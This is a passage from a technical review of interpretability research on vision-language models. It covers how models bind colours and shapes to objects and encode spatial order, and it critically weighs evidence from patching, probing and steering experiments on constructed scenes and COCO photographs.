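For n independent tests with scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a simple confidence interval:

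half-width = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the accepted risk of error. At δ = 0.05, this gives 13.6 percentage points for 100 tests and 4.3 for 1,000. It holds only if researchers fix n in advance. If they check the results as they go and stop when these look good, they need a wider interval. One version that Asiaee describes, which stays valid however often they check, has a half-width of 26 points at 100 tests.

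Cui, Prakash and colleagues resampled their 100 image pairs 2,000 times to get intervals for each model. They found that doubling the sample from 50 pairs had changed the peak effects by a median of only 0.01, which is good evidence that 100 pairs are enough to measure the effect in each model. But each interval covers uncertainty about only one model, and more pairs would not show how other models differ from it.

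To see how much this matters, suppose the true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of τ, and individual results within a model vary with a standard deviation of σ. With m unrelated models and n pairs in each, the variance of the average is

τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

Adding more pairs shrinks only the second term. The figures in the table are invented. They assume an average effect of 40%, a τ of 15 percentage points, and results that are each either a success or a failure.

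| Design | 95% half-width for models in general |
|---|---|
| One model, 100 pairs | 31 points |
| One model, 1,000 pairs | 30 points |
| Two unrelated models, 50 pairs each | 23 points |
| Two models with the same deviation from the average, 50 pairs each | 31 points |
| Ten unrelated models, 10 pairs each | 13 points |

Testing ten times as many pairs in one model hardly narrows the interval, while spreading the original hundred pairs over ten models more than halves it. A real study of one model has a further problem, because researchers can't estimate τ at all.

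The fourth row is an extreme case of a common problem. Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B share a vision encoder, so testing both adds little if an effect depends entirely on the encoder. The five VLMs in the study by Cui, Prakash and colleagues contain at most four different encoders. The two Qwen models may be more informative for a claim about the backbone, though they come from the same developer and probably share much of their training.

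Pairs of models create a similar difficulty. Eleven models form 110 ordered pairs, since carrying a vector from A to B is a different test from carrying it from B to A. Each model appears in 20 of those pairs, so one unusual model can affect all 20. Armstrong and colleagues compared two ways of bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data with replacement to see how much the average changes. In one of their tests, average recovery was 16%. Resampling the pairs as if they were independent gave an interval from 2% to 30%, which excludes zero. Resampling the models gave −23% to 46%. Across their experiments, resampling models gave intervals two to three times as wide as resampling pairs.

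### Which measure supports which claim

IIA is the most direct evidence that the same algorithm recurs. Researchers can test each model at whatever layers suit it, because the algorithm specifies the effect of each swap but not its location in the network. But a high score for one variable supports only that step of the algorithm, so the two-stage account of the coloured squares needs a separate test of each stage.

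Belief shift is better suited to claims about components. Researchers can replace the visual tokens, the object words or the rest of the text at each layer to see which of them carry the difference between two images, then check whether the corresponding parts do so in another model. IIA can also help if they keep the location fixed instead of searching for the best one.

To test whether the same vector transfers, researchers need to compare it with a vector made for the new setting. Between models, they can use recovery for this comparison. Within one model, they can compare the share of failures that a probe from another dataset corrects with the share that a native probe corrects. Cui, Prakash and colleagues did this with probes from What'sUp and COCO-spatial.

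Recovery is a poor measure of whether an effect is equally strong in two models, because it divides the carried direction's effect by the native direction's effect in the same model. For example, a direction might raise accuracy by 20 points in its own model but by only 6 in a second model. If the second model's native direction also raises accuracy by 6 points, recovery is 100%, even though the effect is less than a third as large as in the first model. Showing that the effects are equally strong requires comparing the effects themselves, with the control subtracted and with intervals that reflect the number of models.

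Neither the share of failures corrected nor recovery shows that a model normally uses the mechanism. Both measure what happens after researchers add something, which may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. In the toy network above, for example, no input produces the values 0.45 and 0.50 together. Correcting failures also reveals little about how the model gets other questions right, because failures are cases where its usual computation didn't give the right answer.

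On constructed scenes, patching suggested that Pixtral-12B's backbone computes the order of objects with little help from the vision encoder. Yet strengthening the encoder's ordering directions corrected 27% of the model's errors on the photographs in COCO-spatial, compared with 2% for random directions. This gain could mean that Pixtral uses the encoder's signal on photographs but not on constructed scenes, or that its later layers can respond to a signal they don't normally use. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to remove the signal on photographs where Pixtral answers correctly and see whether it starts to fail, using an equally large disturbance elsewhere as a control.

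## Binding colours and shapes to objects

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. To tell the two pictures apart, a model has to track which colour belongs to which shape, which researchers call binding. They first described a mechanism for it in language models, then looked for something similar in VLMs, mostly with drawn or rendered objects.

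### Binding IDs

Suppose a text says that the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that a language model keeps the two pairs apart by adding a kind of tag, a binding ID, to the vectors of the words in each pair. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, extend the idea to VLMs and write the vector of anything in group k as

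Z = f(x) + b(k)

Here f(x) depends on what the thing is, while the tag b(k) depends only on the thing's group. Objects, colours and items each have their own version of b(k), and the model answers a question about an object by selecting the item whose tag belongs to the same group. If this is right, swapping only the tags should swap the answers.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, using images of two objects rendered in Blender, such as a green sphere and a red cube. The text refers to each object by its colour, but the question refers to one of them by its shape ("What does the sphere contain?"). The model therefore has to connect the sphere in the image with the words "green object", and those words with item P.

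The researchers could estimate the difference between two tags, though they couldn't isolate a single tag. They compared an object's vectors when it belonged to the first group with its vectors when it belonged to the second, and averaged the difference over many pairs of examples. They then added this difference to the first object's vectors and subtracted it from the second's.

Before the intervention, the model answered every question correctly. Afterwards, it gave the original item for none of the questions about the first object and 5% of those about the second. Changing the items' tags instead had nearly the same effect. Changing both, so that objects and items matched again, restored the original answers in 100% and 95% of cases, respectively. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. Damage is an unlikely explanation for these results, because a second disturbance would be unlikely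 to repair the first.

The researchers estimated the differences using shapes, colours and letters that weren't in the test, so the tags work with new content. But the objects always occupied fixed places in the image, so an object's tag might record its place. Saravanan and colleagues changed the position numbers that the backbone uses in its attention calculations, and the answers stayed correct. However, the vision encoder could already have encoded the object's place in the vector, which this check wouldn't detect.

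The experiment would also be harder to run on photographs. Each object covers 5 by 5 tokens, but the interventions worked best when the researchers included a border of three tokens on every side, which raises the total from 25 tokens to 121. In a cluttered photograph, many of the extra tokens would cover other objects. The study is good evidence that an algorithm from language models recurs in one VLM on rendered scenes, but it doesn't test any of the four grains of claim on natural images.

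Training on images may also change how a language model binds things. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that VLMs can outperform the language models they were built from even on text-only tasks, and they attribute this to visual data correcting shortcuts in binding. So a binding mechanism found in a language model may change somewhat when the model is made into a VLM.

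### Position IDs

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, propose that the tag in a VLM does represent a place, and call it a position ID. The first version of their study used one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and simple coloured shapes. The model receives an image and an incomplete caption, and has to describe the one object the caption leaves out. For example, the image might show an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, while the caption mentions the orange triangle and breaks off after "and a".

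The researchers propose that the model first works out where the missing object is, then uses that position to look up the object's features. To find the attention heads responsible for the first step, they ran the model on a second image with the two triangles swapped. The caption was the same, so the missing object was still the purple triangle, but it was now on the left. They took one head's output at the last word of the caption from this second run and put it into the run on the original image. If the head carries the position "left", later heads should look up the object on the left of the original image, and the model should answer "orange". If the head carries the colour purple instead, the answer would not change.

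In the second step, the researchers kept the positions fixed and changed the object, for example by replacing the purple triangle with a pink one. If a head carries the colour, moving its output should then make the model answer "pink".

They scored each head by how much it shifted the model towards the predicted answer:

s = (L*(predicted) − L*(original)) − (L(predicted) − L(original))

L is the model's logit for an answer, which it uses to compute the answer's probability, and the asterisk marks the run with the replaced output. If "orange" starts 3 points behind "purple" and ends 1 point ahead, the score is 4. Averaged over 50 examples, the highest scores were mostly in layers 18 to 21 for the first step and layers 21 to 27 for the second. This fits well with the coloured-squares experiments by Cui, Prakash and colleagues, in which place also came before colour, in nearly the same layers.

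The heads' attention patterns are also consistent with this. Just before the model described an object, the first set attended mainly to the caption's description of the previous object, which the model needs in order to avoid repeating it. The second set attended mainly to the image patches of the object the model was about to describe.

A further experiment tested whether the second set finds the right patches by their position ID. If so, the ID should be part of the patches' keys, which the heads compare with their queries. The researchers placed four objects in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one of them. They computed D, the average difference between the keys at place B and those at place A, and changed the keys to

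K′(A) = K(A) + D and K′(B) = K(B) − D

The researchers swapped the part of the key that depends on place and left the objects' own features where they were. When they did this from layer 21 on, the model named the colour of the object at B instead of the one at A in 93 to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. The swap worked far less well in earlier layers. This is strong evidence for the lookup step, at least when the objects are neatly spaced on a grid.

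### Seven models and two kinds of position

*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, extends the study to seven VLMs: four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters and three LLaVA models. It also adds an earlier step, in which the model must find the places of the objects mentioned in the caption before it can identify the missing object. In Qwen2-VL, the heads for this step are mostly in layers 12 to 16. Heads that select the missing object's place follow in layers 18 and 19, and heads that retrieve its features are in layers 20 to 27.

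The researchers report the same sequence in all seven models, which is much stronger evidence that the algorithm recurs than the first version provided, but the models come from only two families. A separate blog post, *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, reports reproducing most but not all of the results.

The position IDs seem to differ between model families. To test whether they represent an object's place in the image or its place relative to other objects, Assouel and colleagues arranged four objects in a square and moved the square around a three-by-three grid. One object was always in the centre of the grid, but it could be the top left corner of the square in one image and the bottom right in another. In the Qwen models, the vectors for this object depended clearly more on its place in the square than on its place in the image. Idefics2-8B, a VLM from a third family,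 gave similar results. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA-1.5 models, and the researchers suggest that LLaVA's position codes or its much smaller training set could explain this.

The strength of the effect varies too. Models make more binding errors when objects share features, such as a red square and a red circle. Assouel and colleagues found that position IDs are less distinct in images of such objects. They therefore averaged the outputs of the place-selecting heads over images of distinct objects that the model had described correctly. They then inserted these averages when the model processed images with shared features. The table gives the share of missing objects that each model described correctly. The last column divides the gain by the original gap between the two kinds of image.

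| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, after patching | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Accuracy rose in all four models, so weak position IDs probably cause some binding errors. They explain half of the gap in one model but only about a tenth in another. Assouel and colleagues suggest that the patch helped LLaVA-1.5-7B least because its position IDs are imprecise even for distinct objects. That may be part of the reason, but the 13B model gained more than twice as much and was only slightly more accurate on distinct objects.

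### From rendered animals to COCO

To test more realistic images, Assouel and colleagues rendered 200 scenes with a video-game engine. Each shows two animals of different colours on a beach, in a salt desert or in a museum, with realistic light and shadows. The animals' positions vary, but one is always clearly to the left of the other. The researchers estimated the position IDs for "left" and "right" by averaging over several examples, then changed the output o of each selected head to

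o + α(d_target − d_original)

where d is a position ID and α the strength of the intervention. For the heads that retrieve features, they changed the queries instead of the outputs. If it works, the model describes the animal that the caption has already mentioned.

The intervention worked in more than 79% of cases for every model and each of the three sets of heads. Picking one of the two animals at random would work in about half. However, the researchers tried many strengths and numbers of heads and reported the best combination for each model, which probably inflates the results, and they report no random-vector control for this test. The results are still fairly good evidence that the heads they identified on flat shapes also control binding in three-dimensional scenes. The scenes contain only two main objects, though, so they don't test binding in cluttered scenes.

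The experiment on photographs is in an appendix and uses COCO. It isn't obvious which position ID a model gives each object in a photograph, particularly if the IDs are relative to a group. Other features of an image can also affect how a model tags objects. *Uncovering Grounding IDs* (2025) reports that drawing partitions and symbols on an image induces tags that bind objects to their partitions, but ordinary photographs don't have these aids.

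Assouel and colleagues assumed that the order in which a model lists objects reflects its position IDs. They had the model complete a numbered list of the objects in each image and noted the first two. On one set of photographs, they recorded the outputs of the place-selecting heads just before the model named the first object, and averaged them. On other photographs, they gave the model a list that already contained the first object and replaced the same heads' outputs with this average just before it named the second. They predicted that the model would name the first object again, so that, for example, a list that began with "cat" would continue with "cat" instead of "mug".

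The researchers ran this experiment on five models, using the 50, 100 or 200 highest-scoring heads from the experiments with shapes, and concluded that position IDs also play a role in real photographs. They report the success rates only in a bar chart. The experiment supports the claim that the components transfer, because heads they chose using constructed scenes also affect which object the model names in a photograph.

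The repetition has another possible explanation, however. The average comes from a point where the list is still empty, so inserting it later may remove the information that the cat is already listed. The model might then name the cat again simply because it is the most prominent object. In that case the heads would matter, but the average wouldn't have to represent a place. The first object also presumably appears in different places in different photographs, so averaging would tend to blur any code for place. Setting the heads' outputs to zero would be a useful control. If the model then repeated "cat" just as often, the experiment would show only that the heads help it avoid repetition.

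The other kinds of claim remain mostly untested on photographs. The researchers re-estimated the average on COCO, so the experiment doesn't show that a position ID from coloured shapes works there. They did transfer position IDs between tasks on constructed scenes, where adding IDs from the caption task improved answers to questions about spatial relations in the five models that had room for improvement. Experiments on shapes and rendered animals support the full algorithm, but on COCO the researchers intervened only on the heads that select a place, not on those that find the places of mentioned objects or retrieve features. The effect sizes are also hard to compare, because one experiment measured whether the model repeated an item in a list and the other whether it named the other animal.

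### Binding in CLIP

CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image. It encodes the image and the caption separately, each as a single vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. CLIP has no language backbone in which words could attend to image patches, so it cannot carry out the lookup that Assouel and colleagues describe.

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2026) began by confirming that CLIP is bad at binding. Given an image of two objects, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the objects' attributes swapped. It chose correctly 56% of the time on CLEVR images and 50 to 51% of the time on two sets of rendered animals, compared with 50% expected by chance.

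This could mean that the encoders lose the bindings, or that both keep them but represent them in ways that don't match. To find out, the researchers trained probes on each encoder separately, such as one that reads the colour of the cube from the image vector. They tested the probes on object-attribute combinations absent from the training data.

On the three datasets, the probes were right 95 to 99% of the time for images and 99 to 100% for captions. The paper's chance levels of 12 to 25% are too low a baseline, because a probe could guess correctly half of the time from a vector that recorded only which two colours are present, without binding them to objects. A better baseline is the researchers' control, in which they trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. Probes on CLIP's encoders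 were considerably more accurate, particularly for images.

Image accuracy also fell as the number of objects in the CLEVR scenes increased, from about 90% with two objects to around 60% with many. Binding in CLIP's image vectors could therefore be weaker for photographs, which often contain many objects. In a second experiment, however, a classifier predicted from the image vector whether a single red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes, with accuracy above 80% for up to 35 objects.

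If the bindings are present but mismatched, a simple conversion might fix the problem. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied the caption vector by a matrix A before comparing it with the image vector:

score = ⟨image vector, A · caption vector⟩

They left both encoders unchanged and trained only the map A, using captions with swapped words as wrong answers. Accuracy on new images rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, and from 53% to 97% and 50% to 94% on the rendered animals. These baselines differ slightly from those above because they cover only the test images. The map also made the probes for the two encoders more alike, raising the cosine similarity between their weights from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78.

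This diagnosis comes entirely from constructed scenes. Koishigarina and colleagues explain that probing each encoder separately requires a controlled set of objects and attributes, which real-world datasets lack. On photographs, they tested only whether the map improves matching between images and captions. They trained one version on COCO and another on CC3M, which contains about three million captioned images from the web. In the ARO and SugarCrepe benchmarks, the model has to choose a correct caption over an altered one, while in the COCO test it has to retrieve the right match.

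| Test | CLIP | With map trained on COCO | With map trained on CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 68% |
| ARO, relations | 63% | 82% | 78% |
| ARO, word order (Flickr) | 60% | 84% | 83% |
| ARO, word order (COCO) | 48% | 81% | 73% |
| SugarCrepe, added words | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced words | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 62% | 74% | 68% |
| COCO, correct match ranked first | 30% | 41% | 34% |

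The attribute test is the closest to the binding problem on CLEVR, but scores on it rose by only 5 or 6 points, compared with 37 on CLEVR. The larger gains on word order may be partly due to a shortcut, since a map trained to reject captions with shuffled words could learn to prefer captions that read naturally, whatever the image shows. SugarCrepe's wrong captions are fluent and sensible, so this shortcut is less useful there, and the gain of 6 to 12 points on its swapped captions is better evidence that the map recovers bindings in photographs.

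NegCLIP, a version of CLIP in which researchers retrained all 151 million parameters on COCO with similar wrong captions, reached only 71% on the same test. The map achieved most of what full retraining did, so its small gain on attributes doesn't mean the bindings are missing.

The tests on constructed scenes and on photographs also used different models. Koishigarina and colleagues retrained a CLIP with 428 million parameters as a reference on constructed scenes, but the CLIP in the photograph tests has 151 million. The smaller gains on photographs could therefore come partly from the smaller model. The researchers also trained the maps for photographs on captions of photographs, so the results don't show whether a map trained on CLEVR would work on photographs.

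The evidence for CLIP is that the same kind of repair works on photographs, though less well. Since the encoders stayed unchanged, any real gain in binding must come from information that their vectors already contained. These results do not show whether the probes would find each object's attributes as reliably in a photograph as in a CLEVR scene, but researchers could test this directly on photographs with labelled attributes.

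## Spatial order: from coloured squares to COCO photographs

A model has to bind objects to places to say which object is to the left of a chair. Cui, Prakash and colleagues first used coloured squares to work out how VLMs do this, then tested one consequence of their account on COCO photographs. Most of the detail comes from Qwen2-VL-7B, with Gemma-3-4b for comparison. For COCO they relied mainly on Gemma and Qwen2-VL-2B, because the 7B Qwen model made too few errors to correct.

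As described earlier, the vector at the last word of Qwen2-VL-7B's prompt carries a place at layers 20 to 22 and a colour only from layer 23 on. The researchers found the same sequence with composites they made from What'sUp photographs. When they placed the squares on a diagonal and asked about compound relations such as "above and to the left of", the place again appeared at around layers 20 to 22. The diagonal test is relevant to photographs because the objects in them rarely stand in a neat row.

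### Strips of background

Patching at the last word shows when information about the place arrives there, but not where it comes from. To find out, the researchers applied the probe they had trained on the squares' visual tokens to every other token in the image. The probe labelled background tokens above and below each square with that square's place, such as "left", so a map of its output showed three vertical strips. The What'sUp composites also produced strips, and squares on a diagonal produced slanted ones.

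The next experiment tested whether the model uses the strips. Suppose an image shows a red, a green and a blue square, from left to right, and the question asks for the colour to the left of the green square. The correct answer is red. The researchers took a second image with the red and blue squares swapped. They replaced the tokens of the red square in the first image with those of the red square in the second, and did the same for blue. This kept the colour at each place and changed only the order information in the tokens. The answer usually stayed red when the researchers moved only the squares' tokens, but it changed to blue when they moved whole strips, including the background.

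Damage is unlikely to explain this change, because a model that had only lost track of the order would have guessed between red and blue and kept the original answer about half the time. The experiment also tested which source of position information matters more. The red square's tokens were still on the left of the token grid that enters the backbone, but they came from an image in which the encoder had processed that square on the right. The backbone's answers mostly matched the square's position in the encoder, which is the best evidence for the paper's claim that the encoder supplies the main signal.

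The contrast between squares and strips is less clear-cut. Moving only the squares had a weak but nonzero effect, and the measurements were noisier. When the number of image pairs increased from 50 to 100, the peak effects for strips changed by a median of about one percentage point or less, while those for squares changed by 4 points in Qwen2-VL-7B and 6 in Gemma. Strips also contain more tokens. On a 12 by 12 grid, a strip as wide as a square has 24 tokens, only four of which belong to the square. Moving the square together with 20 background tokens from elsewhere would show how much of the difference comes from the number of tokens.

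### Rank and coordinates

The strips could mean that background tokens record the order of nearby objects, or only that every token records its own position. The researchers trained probes at successive layers of the encoder to see when the strips appear. Gemma's encoder adds a learned position vector to each patch before the first layer. A probe trained right after this step already labelled the squares perfectly. On background tokens in a square's column, it gave the matching label an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.20 elsewhere in the image.

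No attention has taken place at that stage, so the background tokens can't contain any information about the squares. The probe must be reading the background tokens' own column. Qwen2-VL's encoder has no such vector and uses position only within attention. Its probe started at chance, and the strips formed over roughly the first five to ten layers.

This is a reason to expect strips in photographs as well, since a position code doesn't depend on what the picture shows. But it also means that some of the "ordering information" may just be coordinates. An earlier test, with probes on two shifted layouts, had suggested that the encoder represents both rank and coordinates. The researchers went back to patching to see which the model *uses*.

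In their example, all three squares are in the right half of the image or at its centre. Red is at the centre, green is next to it and blue is at the far right. The question asks for the rightmost square, so the answer is blue. The second image is the mirror image, with blue at the far left and red at the centre. The researchers replaced the red and blue strips with the strips of the same colour from the mirror image. This gave each square the following combination:

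| Square | Rank from the left | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Red | third | centre |
| Green | second | right of centre |
| Blue | first | far left |

A model that relies on rank should now answer red, and one that relies on coordinates should answer green. Both answers received substantial probability, so the backbone appears to use both kinds of information from the encoder. For Gemma with squares in a vertical column, however, the exchange did not change the answer.

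Questions about COCO photographs can't show whether a mechanism for order ranks the objects or only compares their horizontal coordinates. Each question involves just two objects, and the one with the smaller coordinate is always the first from the left, so both methods give the same answer.

### What the backbone can rebuild

The researchers next tested whether the backbone can determine the order without position information from the encoder. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of an image, and all background tokens with tokens from an empty image. This kept the colours but gave every square the same position information.

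| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 60% | 62% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 57% | 64% | 54% |

Both models had answered nearly all of these questions correctly before. The researchers compare the new scores with a chance level of 33% and conclude that the backbone can partly compensate. That baseline is too low because the question names the middle item, so a model that only ruled out this item and guessed between the other two would be right half the time. Most of the scores are modestly above 50%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's score on objects is below it.

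Patching provides better evidence. After the removal, a red square has the same vectors on entering the backbone whether it is on the left or the right, so swapping the squares' tokens at the input makes no difference. When the researchers swapped them at layers between 11 and 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer switched to the square on the opposite side. The backbone must therefore have added information about order between the input and those layers, which it could do because the tokens kept their original places in the sequence.

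Unlike the encoder's information, this rebuilt information consists almost entirely of rank and is in the tokens of the squares themselves, so the researchers didn't have to move any strips. When they repeated the experiment with the mirrored layout under these conditions, the answer that fits the coordinates received hardly any probability.

The researchers describe the backbone's contribution as a backup. They could study it only on images that the impaired model still got right, which left 18 to 46 of 100 pairs in the diagonal arrangements. It is also unclear how often the backup matters in practice, because the encoder always supplies some order information for ordinary images.

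### Adding order to COCO photographs

Cui, Prakash and colleagues could not use patching on unedited photographs, so they tested a prediction instead. If a model confuses left and right because the encoder's ordering signal is too weak, strengthening the signal should correct some of its errors.

They started with the COCO-spatial questions that a model already answered correctly. For each of the two objects in a question, they averaged the visual tokens inside its bounding box. They then trained one probe to distinguish left from right and another to distinguish above from below. The probes supplied the directions for steering. Each visual token e(t) became

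e(t) + α·p

where p is a probe direction and α is a strength between 1 and 15. The researchers added the directions to all visual tokens, so they didn't need to know where the objects were. They also used all of the learned directions, so they didn't need to know which answer was correct.

Qwen2-VL-2B had answered 264 of 440 questions correctly (60%). With the best strength chosen for each question, the corrections would raise its accuracy to 82%, and Gemma's from 53% to 72%.

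The intervention adds the same vector to every token, so it doesn't directly change the difference between a token on the left and one on the right. Its effect must therefore arise in later nonlinear steps, such as the rescaling before each layer or the softmax in the attention heads. For example, the shift could make the words of the question attend more to the image as a whole.

A more direct way to amplify order would be to multiply the component that each token already has along p:

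e(t) + β·(p·e(t))·p

Here β sets the strength, and p has length 1. Tokens on the left and right would then move further apart. If this corrected as many errors as the uniform shift, a weak ordering signal would be a more convincing explanation.

### How much of the gain survives

The researchers acknowledge that these gains are an upper bound. The table shows the share of errors corrected with the best strength for each question and with the best single strength for all questions.

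| Strength | Qwen2-VL-2B, probe | Qwen2-VL-2B, random | Gemma-3-4b, probe | Gemma-3-4b, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each question | 54.5% | 13.1% | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| Best single strength | 42.6% | 13.1% | 26.8% | 7.7% |

The researchers chose even the single strength on the same questions they used for the score. When they chose it on separate questions, for each model and for horizontal and vertical relations, the probe directions corrected 22 to 38% of the errors, and random directions corrected 0 to 19%. Each of these four results comes from only 21 to 41 questions. For Gemma's left–right questions, the probe direction corrected 9 of 41 errors and random directions corrected 7, a difference too small to be evidence that the direction matters.

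The scoring was also lenient. If a model had originally failed in only one of the two orders of the answer options, the researchers retested only that order. Suppose a model tends to choose whichever option comes first. A vector that made it choose the second option instead would correct its answer in one order and make it wrong in the other, yet the question would count as corrected. Random directions had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is still informative, but the accuracies of 82% and 72% were calculated as if no correct answers had become wrong.

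When the researchers retested all 440 questions at a single intervention strength, Gemma barely improved, but Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%. The intervention corrected about 65 of Qwen2-VL-2B's wrong answers and made about 17 of its correct answers wrong. The evidence that these directions help on photographs is therefore fairly good for Qwen2-VL-2B and weak for Gemma.

Gemma's vertical results on COCO are also hard to reconcile with its results on squares. On the constructed scenes, exchanging strips in a vertical column had no effect on its answers, which the researchers take as a sign that the encoder supplied no vertical order there. On COCO, however, the best single strength corrected 32% of its above–below errors, compared with 24% for left–right. The encoder may supply vertical order when it processes a photograph. Alternatively, adding a vertical direction may correct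 answers even in a model that doesn't normally take vertical order from its encoder, in which case the COCO test would not show that the mechanism found with the squares also operates on photographs.

### Directions from other images

The researchers trained the probes for the main COCO test on objects in COCO photographs, so the test can support the claim that adding order information helps, but not that a vector from constructed scenes works on photographs. They ran further experiments with Qwen2-VL-2B to test directions on a different kind of image.

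A probe trained on the staged What'sUp photographs identified left and right in COCO photographs 86% of the time. Used as a steering direction, it corrected 51 of the 106 left–right errors, compared with 50 for the probe trained on COCO. When the researchers chose the steering strength on separate questions, the What'sUp direction still corrected 47% of the remaining errors (about 15 of 32), while random directions corrected 6% (about 2 of 32). This is the study's strongest evidence that a vector transfers to natural images, though it comes from one model.

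Transfer from COCO to What'sUp was less complete. The COCO direction corrected 32% of the errors on the What'sUp composites, compared with 43% for the direction derived from What'sUp itself. None of these tests used a direction derived from the coloured squares, so it remains unknown whether one would work on photographs.

The COCO left–right direction corrected 33% of the errors on above–below questions, with "left" standing in for "above". A direction from a probe trained on vertical relations corrected 35%. This was the most surprising result, because the left–right probe could barely tell upper from lower objects. It was right only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that both directions share a component for "first" and "second". The result would also make sense if the correction didn't depend much on what the direction represents. Steering with a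 direction for another property of the objects, such as colour, would help to decide between these explanations.

The researchers also tested other relations in the original What'sUp photographs. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the probe directions corrected 68% of errors about "on" and "under" and 76% of those about "in front of" and "behind", compared with 14% and 27% for random directions. The second pair concerns depth, which the patching experiments hadn't covered. In Gemma, the direction for "on" and "under" corrected 53% of errors, compared with 16% for random directions. However, 53 of Gemma's 55 errors were on photographs where the object was on top, so a vector that pushed every answer towards "above" could have achieved the same result.

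The effects were weaker in cluttered photographs than in staged ones for Gemma, but slightly stronger for Qwen2-VL-2B. With the best strength for each question, Gemma's probe directions corrected 68% of errors on the What'sUp composites and 40% on COCO, while Qwen2-VL-2B's corrected 48% and 55%. Subtracting the effect of random directions leaves 45 and 31 percentage points for Gemma, and 34 and 41 for Qwen2-VL-2B. The errors in the two datasets may have different causes, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the mechanism itself becomes weaker or stronger.

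### Are the errors due to weak order?

Adding a vector to every visual token might improve spatial answers but make the model worse at other tasks. To check, the researchers tested both models on 500 questions from each of seven benchmarks that cover other kinds of visual questions. At a strength of 6, the largest loss in either model was 5 percentage points. At a strength of 3, no loss exceeded 2 points, and about three quarters of the benefit on COCO-spatial remained. Much larger strengths did serious harm. At a strength of 13, Qwen2-VL-2B lost 16 points on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs.

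They also compared steering with a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The prompt raised Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on COCO-spatial to 75.2%, above the 70.9% from steering. It corrected 65% of the errors but turned 18% of the correct answers wrong, about three times as many as steering did. Gemma's accuracy fell from 52.7% to 46.4% with the prompt.

The researchers report that Gemma's written reasoning often described the spatial layout correctly even when its final answer referred to the wrong object. For example, when asked where a bird was in relation to a giraffe, Gemma correctly wrote that the giraffe was above the bird, but then answered "above". This happened with a different prompt from the one in the original test, so the errors in that test may have other causes. But if Gemma confuses the two objects there as well, a stronger ordering signal would not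 necessarily help, because the model may already have the layout right.

COCO-spatial is also becoming too easy for tests that depend on errors. Of the 18 models Kamath and colleagues tested in 2023, the best chose the right caption for 71% of the images. Under the stricter scoring with both option orders, Qwen3-VL-8B missed only six of 440 questions. To study how such a model succeeds on photographs, researchers will need interventions that work on its correct answers.

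### Interventions on the photographs themselves

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses horizontally flipped variants of several sets of photographs, including two-object scenes from COCO. Patching needs pairs that differ in only one factor, and a flip changes more than one. Researchers could still exchange strips between the original and flipped versions and use questions about colour as a control, since a flip should leave those answers unchanged.

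Other interventions don't require a second image. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) replaces an object's visual tokens with an average vector computed over the ImageNet photographs, then measures whether the model can still locate the object and name its spatial relation to another. It replaces every token that overlaps with the object's outline, and further versions shrink or enlarge this area by one token.

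The strips suggest extending this method to remove background tokens in an object's column. If spatial order is spread across the background of a photograph, as it is in the constructed scenes, removing only a cup's tokens should often leave the model able to say that the cup is to the left of the plate. Also removing the rest of the cup's column should make the model fail more often than removing the same number of background tokens elsewhere. Enlarging the removed region by one token would not be enough to test this, because the strips in the constructed scenes extend well beyond the objects.

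## Location vectors: from rendered objects to photographs

Kang and colleagues also exchange vectors between a photograph and its mirror image, but they exchange word vectors as well as visual-token vectors. They conclude that a VLM encodes an object's location in the representation of the object's name in the question, as a vector they call a spatial ID. They extract spatial IDs from computer-generated images and add them to a model's vectors while it answers questions about COCO photographs, which directly tests whether a vector from constructed scenes works on natural images.

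### Exchanging a photograph with its mirror image

The researchers take a photograph from COCO-spatial and a question such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" They ask the same question about the mirror image, then patch vectors from the mirror-image run into the original run at one layer of the backbone. They do this separately for all the visual tokens, all the text tokens, and just the words that name the two objects. When a model splits one of those words into several tokens, they use the last one. LLaVA, for example, splits "thermometer" into "therm" and "ometer", so they replace the vector at "ometer".

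In early layers, replacing the visual tokens made the model answer much as it does for the mirrored image, but the effect faded with depth. Replacing the text tokens had little effect in early layers and a growing effect in later ones. The question is the same in both runs, so the text vectors can differ only after the backbone has moved information from the image into them. Replacing the two object names affected the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers. Before that band, the names presumably don't yet contain the location, and after it, the model has passed the information on to later words. In their conference slides, Kang and colleagues call this band the "modality merging point".

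Other words in the question mattered much less. Replacing an equal number of randomly chosen words that don't name objects shifted the answer only slightly.

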